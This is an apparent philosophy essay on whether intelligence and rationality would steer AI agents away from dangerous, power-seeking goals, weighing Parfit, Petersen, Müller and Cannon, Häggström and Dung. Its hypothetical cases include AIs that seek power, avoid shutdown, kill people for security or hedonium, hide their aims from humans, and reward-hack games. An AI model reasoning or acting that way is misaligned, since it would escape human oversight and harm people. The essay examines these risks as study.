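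An agent that checks its values for contradictions might not change its goal either. Many different sets of values are consistent, so an agent that starts with strange values could end up with a consistent but equally strange set. A realist can reply that reflection does more than remove contradictions, since people sometimes come to see that a goal they once had isn't worth pursuing. But people begin with a strong dislike of their own pain and some sympathy for others, and it is unclear whether an agent that began with neither would reach the same conclusions.

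The argument doesn't require moral realism. People who vividly imagine being a slave may become less willing to support slavery, even if there are no moral facts to discover. If engineers built a machine whose values responded to understanding in this way, greater intelligence might improve its goals. This would depend on the machine's design, and the orthogonality thesis implies only that an equally intelligent machine without this feature is possible.

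## Do the irrational goals and the dangerous goals coincide?

Even if very intelligent agents gave up irrational goals, people would be safer only if those were also the dangerous goals. A goal is irrational if there is something wrong with wanting it, but its danger depends on what a capable agent would do to achieve it. The table uses an agent's need for power as a first guide to danger.

| | Much use for power | Little use for power |
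|---|---|---|
| Arguably irrational | As many paperclips as possible | A saucer of mud |
| Often thought reasonable | Lasting security, or the greatest total pleasure | A quiet life |

It is sensible to want a few paperclips, but an agent that wants as many as possible will keep making them after they stop being useful, and it is hard to see what is good about the trillionth one. Like the agent calculating pi, it can always use more matter and energy, including the matter in people.

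Wanting mud is at least as strange as wanting paperclips, but Anscombe's man with the saucer of mud is harmless because he wants so little of it. If he wanted as much mud as possible, he would have reasons to seek power, as the paperclip maker does, although mud would be no more worth having than before.

Few goals seem more reasonable than safety. Someone who wants to be safe tonight can lock the door, but lasting security is much harder. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent raises this to about 90 per cent, but the agent's chance of surviving for a thousand years is still only about 37 per cent. However safe the agent already is, it can use better defences, and it has reason to control other capable agents because they might attack it.

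The goal of hedonistic utilitarianism, a serious though much criticized position in ethics, is the greatest total pleasure. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a superintelligent AI that acts on this view. If the view were true, the AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the AI would kill everyone. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and almost everything else within reach becomes hedonium. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, but an agent that cared only about the greatest total would reject the compromise because it gives up one galaxy.

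The goal of a quiet life belongs in the last cell only if the agent is fairly tolerant of disturbance. An agent that wants never to be disturbed has considerable use for power. But most people who want a quiet life put up with the occasional barking dog, and they need only a modest income and some privacy. Seeking power would also spoil the life they want.

A goal can therefore be irrational without being dangerous, and some dangerous goals are not obviously irrational. These examples don't show how common such goals are. Irrationality might still be a good predictor of danger, just as smoking is a good predictor of lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

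### Ignoring future Tuesdays

Parfit's Tuesday-indifferent hedonist is a poor model of a dangerous agent because his irrationality makes him easy to exploit. Suppose that on Monday he accepts 100 units of pain on Tuesday to avoid 1 unit on Wednesday. When the pain starts on Tuesday, he minds it as much as anyone would, and switching back to the Wednesday pain would save him 99 units. If he values each unit at a dollar, he will pay up to $99 to switch. A con man who charged him $50 and repeated the trick every week would make $2,600 a year, and the hedonist would still suffer 1 unit of pain every Wednesday.

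He could try to prevent this by controlling what he does on Tuesdays. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) discusses Sharon Street's character Hortense, who schedules painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will remember the whole plan and try to escape. Her indifference to future Tuesdays therefore gives her a reason to seek power over her future self, although Street points out that she could pay for the anaesthetic instead.

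Being exploitable doesn't always give an agent a reason to change. Bostrom makes this point about agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A bookmaker could offer such an agent a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. But if the agent never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, it has little to gain by making all its beliefs consistent. Likewise, the hedonist has little to fear from being exploitable if he never meets a con man.

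Much more ordinary attitudes can also make people exploitable. Most people prefer their pains to be in the past rather than the future. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, shows that someone who has this preference and also dislikes risk will take a series of pills as insurance against misfortune and end up with more pain and no benefit. Ahmed similarly argues that people are exploitable if they care less about their distant future selves because they have fewer psychological connections with them, given plausible assumptions about how fast those connections fade. Parfit, by contrast, thought that having fewer connections could be a good reason to care less.

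A paperclip maker that ignores future Tuesdays still has most of its reasons to seek power. Suppose it has 700 days left and one factory that makes 100 paperclips a day. It could instead spend the first 70 days building a second factory and then make 200 a day.

| Days that count | Keep one factory | Build a second factory |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 70,000 | 126,000 |
| Every day except Tuesday | 60,000 | 108,000 |

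Ignoring Tuesdays reduces both totals by a seventh, so building the second factory is still 1.8 times as good as not building it. The paperclip maker also has almost as much reason to avoid shutdown, since it would lose the paperclips it could have made on the other six days.

If the paperclip maker follows Parfit's pattern, it starts to care about Tuesday's paperclips on Tuesday, and a con man can exploit it just as he exploits the hedonist. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* uses "tenseless" for indifference like Indy's, which doesn't lapse on Tuesdays. A tenselessly indifferent paperclip maker never regrets its plans, so the con man can't exploit the change of day. It can also build and make repairs on Tuesdays without losing any paperclips it cares about, so it is at least as dangerous as an ordinary paperclip maker, even though its goal is more arbitrary.

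### What would be left without the irrational goals?

Suppose there are 100 possible goals, of which 40 favour power and would be dangerous in a capable agent. Suppose 60 of the 100 are irrational and capable agents drop them all, leaving 40. The proportion of the remaining goals that are dangerous depends on how many of the 60 were dangerous.

| Dangerous goals removed | Harmless goals removed | Dangerous goals left | Dangerous share of the remaining 40 |
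|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 16 | 40% |
| 15 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 25 | 62.5% |
| 39 of 40 | 21 of 60 | 1 | 2.5% |

Removing the irrational goals lowers the share of dangerous goals only if irrationality is more common among dangerous goals than among harmless ones. In the first row, 60 per cent of each group is irrational, so the dangerous share stays at 40 per cent. In the second row, irrationality is twice as common among the harmless goals, so the dangerous share rises.

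It is hard to say which row is most realistic. Several goals that work against power, such as wanting to be stupid or to shut down for no reason, seem at least as irrational as wanting paperclips, which supports the second row. But few things are worth having in unlimited amounts, so many of the open-ended goals that favour power may be irrational too, which supports the third. Counting goals is also as problematic here as it was for power.

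Even the third row is reassuring only if we know which goals agents adopt when they drop the irrational ones. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, imagines an agent's goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could settle almost anywhere. At the other extreme, every sufficiently intelligent agent would end up with the one goal that true morality prescribes. There might also be a moderate number of goals where agents settle, in which case designers would have to start the agent close enough to a good one.

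Suppose 100 agents each start with a different one of the 100 goals. If the 60 agents with irrational goals switched to the remaining goals in equal proportions, 2.5 per cent of all the agents would have a dangerous goal on average. If all 60 switched to the one remaining dangerous goal, 61 per cent would.

### Do rational goals have to be moral?

We need two premises to conclude that rationality will protect people from capable agents. The first is that all or nearly all dangerous goals are irrational, and the second is that capable agents drop irrational goals. If the first is false, an agent may become perfectly rational and remain a threat. If the second is false, the paperclip maker may keep pursuing its goal, however irrational that goal is.

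The first premise seems hopeless if a goal can be irrational only because it is arbitrary or has nothing good about it. Security is clearly worth having, and wanting it is not arbitrary. But the premise is much more plausible if rational agents also have to respond to moral reasons. An agent that killed everyone to make itself safer would then be ignoring a very strong reason not to, much as Parfit's indifferent man ignores a very strong reason to avoid future agony.

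*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral realism is true, any rational agent, biological or digital, might recognise moral laws as binding. On this view, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the true values voluntarily, even if its designers wanted it to have different ones.

This is the best case for the first premise, but it relies on morality, not on the arbitrariness of the Tuesday case or the pointlessness of the mud. The danger depends on whether the agent cares about people. If the paperclip maker cared about people and used only scrap metal that nobody wants, it would no longer be dangerous, even though its goal would still be pointless. If it wanted to cure cancer and was willing to experiment on everyone, it would be dangerous despite having a worthwhile goal.

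Philosophers who think some goals are irrational may not accept that immoral goals are. Parfit, for instance, wasn't sure that complete egoism was irrational.

Morality might also fail to protect people, as the example of hedonium shows. Müller and Cannon accept that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this position and extinction might not involve harming anyone. They add that if extinction were best, there would be little point in calling it a "risk". But even the right goal can lead a capable agent to harm people seriously. The first premise therefore depends on what morality requires as well as on whether rational agents have to be moral.

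### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen tries to show that a superintelligent agent might become ethical just by making its goals coherent. He starts by noting that even "maximize paperclips" is vague, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is too small or flimsy to hold paper. If a paperclip counts only when somebody has a reasonable chance of using it, the agent needs to leave some paper and some people, which makes it much less threatening.

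Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so Petersen thinks the agent will have to learn what its final goal is. But learning a final goal seems impossible. If the agent has a reason to revise its goal, its real goal must have been something else all along, as Häggström told Lindenfors. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

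He answers that coherence can guide the agent without being one of its goals. If one version of the goal both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, the agent has to revise it. If the agent discovers that a material doesn't exist, it can't coherently aim to make paperclips from that material. People seem to learn their final goals in a similar way. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, we could say he has found a better means to happiness, but "happiness" is so vague that he is also working out what he wants.

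An agent's goals also have to be coherent over time. Petersen thinks Hortense fails this test because she seems to change her final goals twice a week. This is a problem for Bostrom, who says both that Parfit's Tuesday-indifferent man could have perfect instrumental rationality and that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their goals. Petersen seems right about agents whose preferences change every Tuesday, but an ordinary paperclip maker wants the same thing every day, so it doesn't have this fault.

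Petersen observes that because software can copy itself, there may be no sharp line between an agent's future self and a descendant with the same goal. A coherent agent directs both towards its own goal. He argues that it must also see that its predecessors, including its human designers, directed it towards theirs. It can work out why they wanted paperclips and why they wouldn't want to be turned into them. Even if its designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge, other people's goals helped to shape hers, so the agent has to consider those too. It therefore looks for a coherent way to fit everyone's goals together, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

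The argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's successors to its predecessors. A paperclip maker wants its successors to make paperclips because that will increase the number of paperclips. Adopting its designers' other goals would usually reduce that number. It may study their intentions to learn what they meant by "paperclip", but it need not share them.

The argument is more convincing while the agent is still unsure of its goal. It then has a reason to ask its designers what they meant, and so not to kill them before they can answer. How long this protects them depends on when the agent thinks it has learned enough.

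Petersen accepts several limits to his argument. Coherence alone doesn't rule out dangerous goals, and he cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a completely coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. A goal may also be simple enough to need no learning, for instance if programmers specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip. Petersen says that if an agent with such a goal could become superintelligent, we would still be in "serious trouble".

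He thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent agents will automatically be ethical, partly because his argument depends on several claims all being true. If it depended on six independent claims, for example, each would have to be about 82 per cent likely for there to be a 30 per cent chance that all six were true.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk depends on using the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as follows:

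- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

They think the first premise is about general intelligence, the broad range of abilities that people have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They accept both premises on these readings, but then the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

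Using general intelligence in both premises doesn't solve the problem. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so someone raised to count sand might later decide it wasn't worth doing. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent agent couldn't do the same. They say the orthogonality thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" if it were about general intelligence.

Müller and Cannon also consider using instrumental intelligence in both premises. Programs already play Go far better than people do, but they pose no threat because they consider only the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think this couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They conclude that any line between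 the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary.

Defenders could reply that no goal is better than any other, or that an AI might see what is right without being motivated to do it. Müller and Cannon answer that defenders would have to argue for these further assumptions. They also acknowledge that they may be wrong, and that AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

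Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A Go program that robs a bank to bribe its opponent reasons about much more than the board, but its goal is still to win at Go. He agrees that a superintelligent program could consider moral claims, but distinguishes this from concluding that they are true. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

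Müller and Cannon discuss the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If it means less pleasure or more suffering, the Go program may accept the claim but not act on it. This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, because the program can understand every thought on Müller and Cannon's list while acting only on those that help it win.

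Häggström's answer could fail if some moral claims are true whatever an agent wants. He says that for morality to change the program's goal, moral realism would have to be correct, along with two other controversial views:

- **Moral cognitivism:** in the sense he uses here, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the true morality is.
- **Moral internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it requires is compelled to act on it.

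He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. But he admits that, if true, it would undermine his answer to Lindenfors, which assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips.

Häggström is uncertain about the Tall Order, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it. If each of the three views has an independent 50 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 12.5 per cent. A 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would then fall to 17.5 per cent, even assuming that the true morality would protect people. His own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is roughly 10 per cent.

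Tarsney makes the more modest point that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare, the objective moral good or avoiding power. So if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, then before releasing an agent we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't. To answer him, we would need strong evidence that capable agents drop their dangerous goals, not just that they sometimes might.

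### Knowing what is right without caring about it

Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligent agent could understand morality perfectly and still have terrible goals. He grants that intelligence and moral competence seem connected. In a summary of the paper, he cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, although Werner Heisenberg was an exception.

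The philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning moral values and learning about other features of the world may depend on each other. If so, AI systems might usually acquire moral abilities as they become more intelligent.

Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not moral abilities. A superintelligent agent might write the best ethics papers in the world but want only paperclips. It could probably reconsider this goal but, like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, would usually have no motive to change it. Thorstad adds that an agent that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to benefit from telling us, and if it understood morality well, it would also know what to say instead.

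People sometimes change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligent agent wouldn't. He suggests that an AI's final goal may resemble the basic human drives to breathe and eat, which people don't revise. This is not entirely convincing, since hunger strikers can override their drive to eat for the sake of a cause. He also suggests that intelligence and final goals may be independent in AI systems even if they are not in people.

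Moral internalism seems to offer a way around this reply. Its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must have a reason to do it or be motivated to do it. Dung concentrates on the version about motivation. If that version is true, a superintelligent agent that knew what was right would have to be motivated to do it.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would favour both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

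He argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us. Suppose an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, perhaps because it didn't really grasp the concept. That conclusion affects how we describe the AI, but doesn't prevent it from killing anyone. Many internalists also accept only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligent agent might be neither, or other motives might outweigh its moral ones.

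An AI that can't make genuine moral judgements might still be better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. Müller and Cannon could object that such an AI isn't fully superintelligent, because it lacks an ability that people have, but it could be dangerous whether or not we call it superintelligent.

Dung thinks a critic of the orthogonality thesis should try to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities. He finds some evidence against that claim in reinforcement learning, which can train systems to be very good at maximizing many kinds of reward. For example, some systems that play video games learn to go in circles indefinitely because this earns points, even though it has nothing to do with playing the game properly. He leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce an agent able to handle complex tasks across the real world, and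 whether the same holds for other kinds of training.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the kind of argument Dung asks for. It describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore concludes that scenarios in which a superintelligent AI turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic.

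This may be a good reason to doubt that intelligence can develop without any values, but it doesn't show that those values would be good for anyone else. An agent that had to value its own survival to become intelligent would probably not sacrifice itself for paperclips. But it would still have a reason to seek power, because its final goal would be something like lasting security.
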